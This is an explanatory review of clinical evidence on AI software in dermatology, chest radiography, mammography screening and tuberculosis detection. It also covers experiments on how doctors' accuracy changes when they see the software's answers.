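DermaSensor, which US regulators authorised in January 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists, uses scattered light rather than photographs. The doctor holds a probe against the skin, the probe sends in light, and software analyses the light that the tissue scatters back. Rulers and ink at the edge of a picture therefore cannot cause the errors they cause in a CNN, but DermaSensor's results do not show how accurate image classifiers are.

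*Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024) describes the main trial behind the device's authorisation. The trial tested detection of any of the three main skin cancers in 1,579 lesions from 1,005 patients at 22 primary care centres. The device had a sensitivity of 95.5%, compared with 83% for the primary care doctors. Its specificity was 20.7%, meaning it flagged about four in five harmless lesions. A summary table in the same article gives a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 21.0%.

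Of the lesions that the device cleared, 96.6% were free of cancer. Together with the sensitivity and specificity, this implies that about 14% of all the lesions were cancers and that about one in six positive results was correct. A doctor who biopsied or referred every suspicious lesion would have been right about one time in seven. A positive result therefore adds almost nothing to the doctor's suspicion, and the device is useful mainly when the result is negative.

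Venkatesh and colleagues report that 97.1% of the patients were White and that about 13% had one of the two darkest skin types. These figures are hard to reconcile, and neither measures accuracy by skin type. MelaFind, an earlier light-based device for dermatologists, had a specificity of about 10%, and the resulting unnecessary biopsies contributed to its withdrawal.

### Biopsies, stage and deaths

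The German, Swedish and Basel studies and DermaSensor's pivotal trial measured accuracy but did not count biopsies that patients avoided because of the software. The New York study came closer, but its 171 lesions were spared biopsy only in answers to a questionnaire. DERM did change what happened to patients, but Thomas and colleagues could not tell whether biopsies or discharges had changed because they had no reliable figures from before DERM was introduced.

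*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a randomised trial in which researchers added whole-body 3D photography, repeated dermoscopy and remote review by dermatologists to the usual care of 315 adults at high risk of melanoma. These patients had more biopsies or excisions than those who received only usual care. Over two years their care cost more, and doctors found a similar number of cancers. Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, class what appears to be the same trial as AI-assisted surveillance. Because the patients received the whole package, the trial cannot show how much of the increase in procedures was due to software. Ivanovic and colleagues found only three randomised trials in 22 years of research on AI in dermatology, and one of those was about acne treatment.

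None of the studies compared stage at diagnosis or deaths between patients assessed with and without the software. Marchetti and colleagues recorded the thickness of the invasive melanomas (a median of 0.56 millimetres), but every patient followed the same path to biopsy, so the software could not have led to earlier detection. Thomas and colleagues list time to treatment, stage and survival among the data that companies should collect in future.

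## Chest X-ray and mammography software tested in hospitals

Large randomised trials of radiology software have followed patients until a cancer diagnosis, but no such trials yet exist for skin cancer software. An English trial found that chest X-ray software did not lead to earlier diagnosis. In a Swedish trial, screening with mammography (breast X-ray) software detected more cancers and reduced the amount of reading radiologists did. Both trials tested software that works alongside radiologists, but some products now work without them.

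### From one finding to whole reports

CheXNet at first detected one finding and was later extended to 14, and commercial products soon detected more. In 2019 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for ChestEye, which detects 75 findings, according to *Oxipit*, a page by Sectra, the imaging company that bought Oxipit in April 2026.

Some products mark findings on the image for the radiologist. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which US regulators cleared in September 2026, marks four types of finding: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities in the middle of the chest, and problems in the space around the lungs, such as pneumothorax. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) adds that the software runs on a foundation model that also underlies a product European customers already use.

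Some newer products draft the radiology report. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes Aidoc's First Read, which analyses a chest X-ray and produces preliminary report text. Harrison.ai's software also uses the patient's earlier images and reports and their clinical history, none of which CheXNet had, and a radiologist edits and approves each draft. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the drafting software is for investigational use only and US regulators have not cleared it.

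Most published evidence on software that drafts X-ray reports comes from stored images. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023), emergency doctors, who receive such reports in their work, rated reports on X-rays from 500 patients, one per patient. They judged the software's reports about as accurate and well written as those of the hospital's radiologists, and better written than those of a remote reading service. The study did not test whether patients fared better. Microsoft researchers have since trained a drafting model, MAIRA-X, on 3.1 million chest X-ray studies. According to *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, it also describes the patient's lines and tubes, which radiologists find repetitive to report.

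### Moving suspicious X-rays up the queue

Jeremy Irvin had suggested using CheXNet to sort waiting patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a trial of the same idea for lung cancer. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested for 86,945 adults at five NHS trusts (hospital groups) between July 2023 and December 2024.

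The trial used qXR, software from the Indian company Qure.ai that looks for 29 kinds of finding. Each working day, each site was randomly assigned to have the software's alerts, which moved suspected abnormal X-rays up the queue, on or off. Radiologists could see the software's marks on the images throughout the trial, so the trial tested only the reordering, not whether having the software is better than not having it.

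| Median time from X-ray to | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant; the stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, explained the result in an announcement from his hospital trust, UCLH (2026): "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 patients had a scan within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day.

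An earlier trial without software supports his explanation. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, reported on them immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, but the difference was large. The radiographers reported while patients were still in the department and the hospital could act on the results, whereas the software brought the report forward by 13 hours, to a time when most patients had gone home.

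Woznitza and colleagues call their null result conclusive, which is a little too strong for the time to diagnosis. They planned the trial to detect a 16% fall, from 63 days to 53, and the confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups (0.83 to 1.16) just includes an improvement of that size. The result for CT scans is firmer, since the interval excludes any improvement of more than 7%. However, many of those scans had nothing to do with the X-ray.

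The published counts also weakly suggest that the alerts led to more CT scans. With alerts on, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT scan within two weeks, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) with alerts off. If patients were independent of each other, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. But patients who came on the same day shared staff and scanners, so the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers compared how long these patients waited for a scan (a median of eight days in both groups) but not how many had one. If the alerts did lead to extra scans, those scans did not lead to more lung cancer diagnoses. There were 269 diagnoses with alerts on and 289 with alerts off.

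Weaker study designs had given more encouraging results. The researchers presented favourable interim figures at a conference in 2024, as AuntMinnie reported in *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. Woznitza and colleagues also describe two studies that compared hospitals before and after they installed chest X-ray software. In the Scottish study, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, and in the English one, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6. Both hospital services had reorganised their lung cancer care at the same time, and the Scottish one had hired an extra radiologist, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed.

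### Disagreements and missed cancers

In LungIMPACT, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30%). Expert reviewers looked at 26,505 of these and found something worth acting on in 4,994, about 19%. The paper's abstract gives this last count as 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. The software had marked 7,089 nodules on the reviewed X-rays, and the reviewers accepted 1,306.

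Some of the rejected marks may have deserved more attention. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 150 (2.6%) of the 5,783 cases where reviewers had rejected a nodule mark, compared with 0.6% for all X-rays in the trial. The table shows how the software and the report classified the X-rays of everyone later diagnosed with lung cancer.

| Software | Radiology report | Lung cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
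|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The software classified 503 of the 558 X-rays as abnormal (90%), compared with 472 (85%) in the reports. This comparison is not fair because the radiologists could see the software's marks and an X-ray counted as abnormal for any reason, including an enlarged heart. The 53 cancers in the second row are still the strongest sign in the trial that the software could help patients. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few in which the person reading the X-ray clearly made an error, and they plan to study the cases in detail.

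A hospital can also run the software after the radiologist has finished, to catch missed findings. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* tested this on 25,104 X-rays at two hospitals. The software found a discrepancy between image and report in 5,289. A radiologist working for the vendor's service narrowed these to 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists agreed that 35 were relevant misses, mostly nodules. Someone therefore has to review about 150 alerts for every confirmed miss. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down" because radiologists must work out which detections are true.

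### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

Software saves the most work if it removes X-rays from the queue altogether. Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen, whose group has tested several commercial products, thinks software is good enough to recognise normal X-rays but should not diagnose disease on its own, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*.

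His group's study *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) shows how such a system works. The software gave each X-ray 85 scores for different findings. Its manufacturer rescaled them to a common range and used the highest as the score for the whole X-ray, so one suspicious finding was enough to keep an X-ray in the queue. If the score falls below a threshold, the software reports the X-ray as normal. Two chest radiologists had labelled 1,961 X-rays from four Danish hospitals, 1,231 of them as remarkable, and the researchers compared the software's results at each threshold with these labels. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

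| Sensitivity at the threshold | Unremarkable X-rays cleared, of 730 | Remarkable X-rays cleared, of 1,231 | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

When researchers set the software to match the written reports' sensitivity of 87.2%, it made more critical misses than the reports did. A radiologist who did not know the source of each error graded 27 of the software's misses as critical, compared with 14 of the reports'. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner explains that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation and the software does not. The software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to make no more critical misses than the reports. Even at 98.0%, it cleared an X-ray with a tumour that looked like harmless thickening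 of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and sent the patient for a CT scan.

Plesner's group chose these thresholds on the same images it used for the test, so they may not hold at another hospital, and the group asked for a prospective study first. A threshold can work very badly at a new hospital, as happened with the CNN that Chapagai and colleagues took from the NIH to Stanford. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes how the company tries to deal with this by introducing its autonomous product, ChestLink, in steps. The company first runs the software on a hospital's old X-rays, then has staff check its reports on new ones, and only then lets it report alone.

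Both the work this saves and its safety depend on who is having the X-ray. The first row of the table shows results from *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023). The rest of the table covers four studies from a review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers reconstructed most of the underlying counts from published accuracy figures.

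| Setting | X-rays | Abnormal | Cleared by software | Abnormal among the cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 72% | 9% | 10 of 130 |
| Singapore general hospital | 20,944 | 61% | 29% | 299 of 5,989 |
| East Kent hospitals, UK | 993 | 50% | 39% | 3 of 390 |
| Korean health checks | 5,887 | 11% | 43% | 18 of 2,526 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 72% | 749 of 936,252 |

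The Danish software missed 0.9% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 3.8% at the visa centres. But about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. At the visa centres it was about one in 1,250, because nearly everyone there was healthy. The Danish figure is less alarming than it looks, because only one of the ten abnormal X-rays the software cleared was critical. It missed one of 617 critical X-rays, while the radiologists' reports missed 39 of 597.

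Of these five studies, only the one in Singapore was prospective. Vasilev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the software is ready for clinical practice, but their review contains several reasons for caution. The only other prospective study in the review is their own, from Moscow, where software cleared 55% of 575,549 preventive X-rays. The review lists no false alarms for that study, which would mean that 45% of people at a routine check had an abnormal X-ray, although the reviewers put the usual range at 1% to 20%. The study probably counted every X-ray the software did not clear as abnormal, in which case its specificity of 100% is meaningless. The 290 reported misses, about one in 1,100 cleared X-rays, are more informative. The review also lists a Dutch study as clearing 53% of all X-rays. That study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’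 workload*, reports that software could identify half of the normal ones, which would cut the reporting work by 15%.

Oxipit's product has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays on its own. Such reporting is illegal in the UK. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign each report, and that the report must evaluate the image in light of the clinical question. They give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. X-rays show only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH, so a "normal" result from software could wrongly reassure such a patient.

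In LungIMPACT, the software called 55 of the 558 lung cancer patients' X-rays normal, and radiologists reported 22 of those as abnormal. Those 22 give a rough idea of what a hospital would miss if the software reported X-rays without a radiologist. A more cautious threshold would catch some of them but would clear fewer X-rays as normal.

Nash and colleagues point out that errors would also become harder to find, since hospitals normally audit software by comparing it with radiologists' reports. They suggest that radiologists keep reading a random sample of the cleared X-rays. They add that nobody has settled who is liable for an error, and that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays might lose their sense of what normal looks like. They cite a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology and 5% supported its autonomous use.

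### The MASAI trial of breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could make some of the second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without software.

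*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed or that were not yet visible at the time, and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning it was designed to show that the new method was not worse by more than a fixed margin, in this case 20%. The last two rows come from earlier publications, as summarised by ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

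| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more | |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% less | |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Screening with software narrowly passed its test because the upper end was below 1.20. News reports, including one from ecancer, presented the same ratio as a 12% reduction in later cancers, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The group with software also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger (38 against 48), but the researchers present these counts only as description.

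The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers that appeared in the two years after screening, that were found at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply roughly 82 interval cancers with software and 93 without, and therefore about 338 and 262 cancers found at screening. Screening with software found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

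Most of the extra cancers, then, would not have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared later, at the next screening round or as a lump, and finding those early may help the women. Others might never have caused illness. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and treating it only harms the woman. The formula counts both kinds as successes, so we can't tell them apart from the rise in sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds could help, because if the software mostly finds cancers early, the next round should find fewer in the group that had it.

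Gommers and colleagues waited two years for missed cancers to appear. A reader study could not have produced this information, because it can score readers only against cancers that somebody has already found. They also ran the software at the true frequency of breast cancer, around five or six cases per 1,000 women, and measured how much reading the radiologists did. Random assignment made the two groups alike in age and risk, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from how the radiologists and the software worked.

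### Applying the result to chest X-rays

MASAI's method applies to chest X-rays much better than its result does. Breast screening looks for one disease and already has an organised route from a suspicious image to a biopsy. Each mammogram also already had two readers, so the software could remove one reading and a radiologist would still look at every examination. In LungIMPACT, one radiologist or specially trained radiographer read each X-ray, so removing that reading would leave no human reader. MASAI therefore does not support chest X-ray software that reports on its own.

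MASAI does not support autonomous mammography, because every mammogram in it had at least one human reader. In September 2026 the company Vara received a European certificate that lets its software report normal mammograms in 32 countries without a radiologist's review, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

The software in MASAI influenced which cancers the radiologists found, while in LungIMPACT it changed only the order in which they read the X-rays. A trial that compared reading chest X-rays with and without software could therefore still find a benefit. Woznitza and colleagues know of one other randomised trial of chest X-ray prioritisation, which is under way in Glasgow. Neither MASAI nor LungIMPACT has reported whether fewer patients died.

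### Tuberculosis and places without radiologists

Rajpurkar and colleagues hoped in 2017 that software like CheXNet would bring expert image reading to parts of the world with few radiologists. The trials in England and Sweden have little bearing on that hope, because both countries have radiologists to read the images, though too few. Tuberculosis screening is the closest to the use they hoped for.

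Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has conditionally recommended that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over. It rates the evidence as low in certainty. WHO based the recommendation on three evaluations of software in different populations and could not combine their results into one estimate, according to its *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*. In June 2025 WHO approved six products, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice republished by EATG, a European HIV patients' group.

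The task suits software better than detecting pneumonia did. The software gives a score, and people above a threshold provide sputum for a laboratory test that looks for the bacterium. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more test rather than a course of treatment, and researchers can check the software against laboratory results instead of other readers' opinions. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), written for Médecins Sans Frontières, adds that the score is available immediately, which matters where no expert can read the image.

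The laboratory test is an imperfect reference standard because it misses some cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* compared three products on 483 people in South Africa who lived with tuberculosis patients, and followed them for a median of 4.6 years. At the start, 23 people had tuberculosis, but routine testing of a single sputum sample found only seven of them. Collecting more samples revealed the other 16. The products had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91 for the 23 cases, with wide confidence intervals. More than 30% of the people who scored above the recommended thresholds but tested negative on routine sputum, and so looked like false alarms, turned out to have tuberculosis, either on the extra samples or during follow-up.

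The opposite error is harder to measure because screening programmes rarely test the sputum of people with low scores, so any tuberculosis among them goes undetected. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study of people screened in Uganda with portable X-ray machines, addressed this by using a very low score threshold for sputum testing, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also examined whether thresholds that varied by age and sex would work better than a single one.

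In July 2026 Swiss TPH's *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool* (2026) reported a community study in South Africa and Lesotho in which software-read X-rays helped to find tuberculosis, including in people without typical symptoms, whom a programme that only asks about coughs and fevers would miss. All participants had software-read X-rays, and the researchers compared the software alone with the software plus a blood test, so the study cannot show how many cases a human reader would have found. Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced tuberculosis diagnosis with computer-aided chest X-ray and urine LAM in adults*, ran a randomised trial in hospital patients with HIV, but they combined the software with a urine test, so it is hard to separate their effects.

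The 2017 hope still needs to be tested for chest diseases other than tuberculosis. The LuAna trial will give general practitioners in places with few resources software that marks findings such as consolidation, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. According to its protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the main outcome is how often the doctors' readings agree with those of a panel of expert radiologists. The trial will not measure whether patients recover sooner.

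## Experiments on doctors who see the software's answer

General practitioners in the LuAna trial will see the software's marks and then decide for themselves, which is how most products work. The 2017 studies compared software with doctors, so they did not measure how accurate doctors are after seeing the software's answer. That accuracy cannot be calculated from the separate accuracies of the doctors and the software.

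### Why two accuracies do not give a third

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 75 of 100 patients, and the software does so for 85. Both are right for 65 patients, only the doctor is right for 10, only the software is right for 20, and both are wrong for 5. They disagree on 30 patients, and the accuracy of the pair depends on which answer the doctor chooses for those 30.

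| When they disagree, the doctor | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| always keeps her own answer | 75 |
| always takes the software's answer | 85 |
| tosses a coin | 80 (on average) |
| keeps 4 of her 10 right answers and accepts 4 of the software's 20 | 73 |
| always picks whichever is right | 95 |

A doctor who abandons a correct answer for the software's wrong one shows automation bias. One who keeps a wrong answer when the software is right shows automation neglect. The doctor in the fourth row does both, and ends up less accurate than if she had never seen the software's answer.

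The best possible result also depends on how much the doctor's and the software's correct answers overlap. If the software were right about every patient whom the doctor gets right, they would disagree about only 10 patients, and the best possible result would be 85. When Heinlein and colleagues suggested that doctor and software together could beat either alone, they were in effect assuming the last row, where the doctor always knows which answer to believe.

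### Trainee doctors with skin cancer software

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies of clinicians who diagnosed skin cancers with and without help from deep learning software. With the software, sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Clinicians at every level of experience improved, and those outside dermatology improved most.

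| | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with software | Specificity alone | Specificity with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Others, such as family doctors and nurse practitioners | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

With the software, the last group did about as well as dermatologists without it. The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. Eight of the 12 reviewed studies took place in experimental settings, and in five the researchers had not tested the software on outside images. In nine, the same doctor judged each case first alone and then with the software, so any benefit of a second look counted as a benefit of the software.

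One of the pooled studies measured the effect of a second look alone. Kim, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, had 18 trainee doctors at two Korean hospitals examine 285 patients with suspicious growths. For 144 patients, the trainees gave a diagnosis, uploaded a photograph to a 2019 version of ModelDerm, saw its three most likely diagnoses and could then revise their own. For the other 141, they only looked at the photographs again.

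The trainees' accuracy rose from 46.5% to 58.3% with the software and from 46.1% to 51.8% with the second look alone, so about half of the software group's gain could have come from thinking again. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.27), although the study was small and the least experienced doctors saw more of the software group's patients.

After seeing the software's suggestions, the trainees changed 41 diagnoses, 29 to right answers and 12 to wrong ones. Their correct diagnoses rose from 67 to 84 out of 144, which fits these counts only if all 12 wrong answers replaced correct ones (67 + 29 − 12 = 84).

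The trainees made more correct diagnoses after seeing the software's answer, but they did not find more cancers. Judged by their first-choice diagnosis, they recognised 18 of 23 cancers before and 17 afterwards, while the number of harmless growths they correctly identified as harmless rose from 107 to 114 of 121. The software's own first choice was a cancer for only 12 of the 23. Kim and colleagues suspect that training on very many pictures of harmless conditions biased the software towards harmless diagnoses.

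*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022) gave stronger evidence from a randomised trial of the next version. At one Korean hospital, 576 patients were randomly assigned to be diagnosed by trainees with or without the software's help. The trainees diagnosed 53.9% of patients correctly with the software and 43.8% without it (p = 0.019). The whole gain came from trainees with no dermatology training, who scored 54.7% with the software and 30.7% without it. Dermatology residents did not improve significantly.

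Kim's doctoral thesis, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (2022), gives more detail on the trial, with figures that differ slightly from the published ones. The software alone was right 49% of the time, compared with 30% for the untrained doctors and 50% for the residents before they saw its answer. That may be why only the untrained doctors improved with its help. With the software, those doctors listed a cancer among their possible diagnoses for 16 of 20 cancer patients, compared with 9 of 16 without it, but there were too few patients to rule out chance (p = 0.24). Accuracy did not improve over the first ten cases, so a short test may understate how much doctors gain once they are used to a product.

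When all three of the software's top suggestions were wrong, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2%. By the thesis's figures, this happened with about 27% of patients. If the 12.2% means percentage points, wrong suggestions lowered overall accuracy by about three points, but gains on other patients outweighed that loss. Only eight trainees took part, and their individual changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 41.

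### Radiologists who underweight the software

The largest radiology experiment found no average benefit from showing radiologists the software's probabilities. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first issued in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of findings on chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the X-ray plus the patient's history, the software's probabilities, or both. Five chest specialists, who saw the X-rays and histories, provided the reference standard. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the CheXNet study, is a co-author, and the software came from the same Stanford group.

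The software had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of radiologist and software would have reached 0.88. Seeing the software's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the software's, but did not make them significantly more accurate on average. It also slowed the radiologists by about 4%. Seeing the patient's history reduced their error by 4%, although part of that may be because the specialists had seen the same history.

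The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The software helped when it was confident that a finding was absent or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when its output was in the middle of the range or when the radiologist had already been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). The evidence in the software's output is a ratio, which states how many times more common that output is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. The model is

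log(odds after) = b × log(evidence from the software) + d × log(odds before)

An ideal reader would have b = d = 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the software's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. For example, if a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20% and the software then gives an output that is four times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't, she should move to 50%, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent. With the measured weights, she moves to about 30%.

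Automation neglect alone would not have made the radiologists worse, but they also made the mistake of treating the software's output as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow already worries the radiologist, and the software gives a middling probability that is still higher than for most patients. On its own, that output suggests disease. But if it is lower than expected for a shadow this worrying, she should become less worried. In 22.5% of readings, treating the two as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction.

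Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. The radiologists differed widely in how much the software helped or harmed them. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without the software did not predict who benefited, so a few weak or inexperienced readers do not seem to explain the disappointing average.

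Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and their benefit from the software on another, and found no link between the two. Measuring both on the same patients would have suggested that weaker radiologists benefit more, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases without software will probably do better on those cases the next time, whatever help she has. This problem does not affect the gain for untrained doctors in the skin studies, because the researchers grouped the doctors by training and not by their scores. The untrained doctors were also much further behind the software than most qualified radiologists were.

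The software's errors predicted the effect much better. On a scale from 0 to 100, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the software's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, and rose by 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Errors that large were rare, but the radiologists often failed to recognise them.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how much wrong advice affects radiologists' readings. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks) that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

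The table compares this experiment with two others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, some of which had false alarms from software. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the English breast screening programme judge 60 mammograms without software and again six weeks later with a commercial product. The software had missed the cancer on 14 of the mammograms.

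| Readers | Measure | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, inexperienced | Correct category | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
| Mammography, moderately experienced | Correct category | 81.3% (correct advice) | 24.8% |
| Mammography, very experienced | Correct category | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | False-alarm scans rated normal | 63.3% (no advice) | 23.3% |
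| Brain scans, moderately experienced | False-alarm scans rated normal | 60.0% (no advice) | 46.7% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | False-alarm scans rated normal | 63.3% (no advice) | 63.3% |
| Breast screening, median 14 years' experience | Cancers found | 71% (no advice) | 39% |

The first three rows exaggerate the harm of wrong advice because Dratsch and colleagues compared it with correct advice instead of no advice, so part of the 60-point gap is the help that correct advice gave. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

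Taib and colleagues used real software, and their comparison with unaided reading is more informative. Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, a typical reader found about ten alone and five or six with the software. But the software made an error in nearly half of the 60 cases, far more than a screening clinic would see. If software missed 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' detection rate for those 10 fell from 71% to 39%, readers would miss about three more of them. They would have to find about three more among the other 90 to compensate. The extra cancers found in the MASAI trial suggest that they may well do so.

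Experiments with other mixes of cases had less alarming results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and had a higher AUC with software. RSNA reported no evidence of a change in sensitivity or specificity. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis on layered breast X-rays, found no significant improvement with software for junior or senior radiologists.

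Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the software too little weight on average, but a radiologist who does this can still show automation bias and be misled when the software is badly wrong. The experiments also differed in ways that affect trust. Dratsch and colleagues gave a ready-made answer after ten correct ones in a row, whereas Agarwal and colleagues gave probabilities and showed the radiologists 50 examples of the software's output beforehand.

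A 2025 study of X-ray reading, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found that readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. If these averages held elsewhere, software would raise readers' average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. Most software is right far more often than that, but its wrong advice can still harm particular patients.

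### Skill after regular use

The experiments above were not designed to detect whether using the software makes doctors worse at working without it. The longest part of the Agarwal study had four sessions at least two weeks apart, and Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists changed over time. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test doctors without the software before and after months of regular use, and compare them with similar doctors who never had it.

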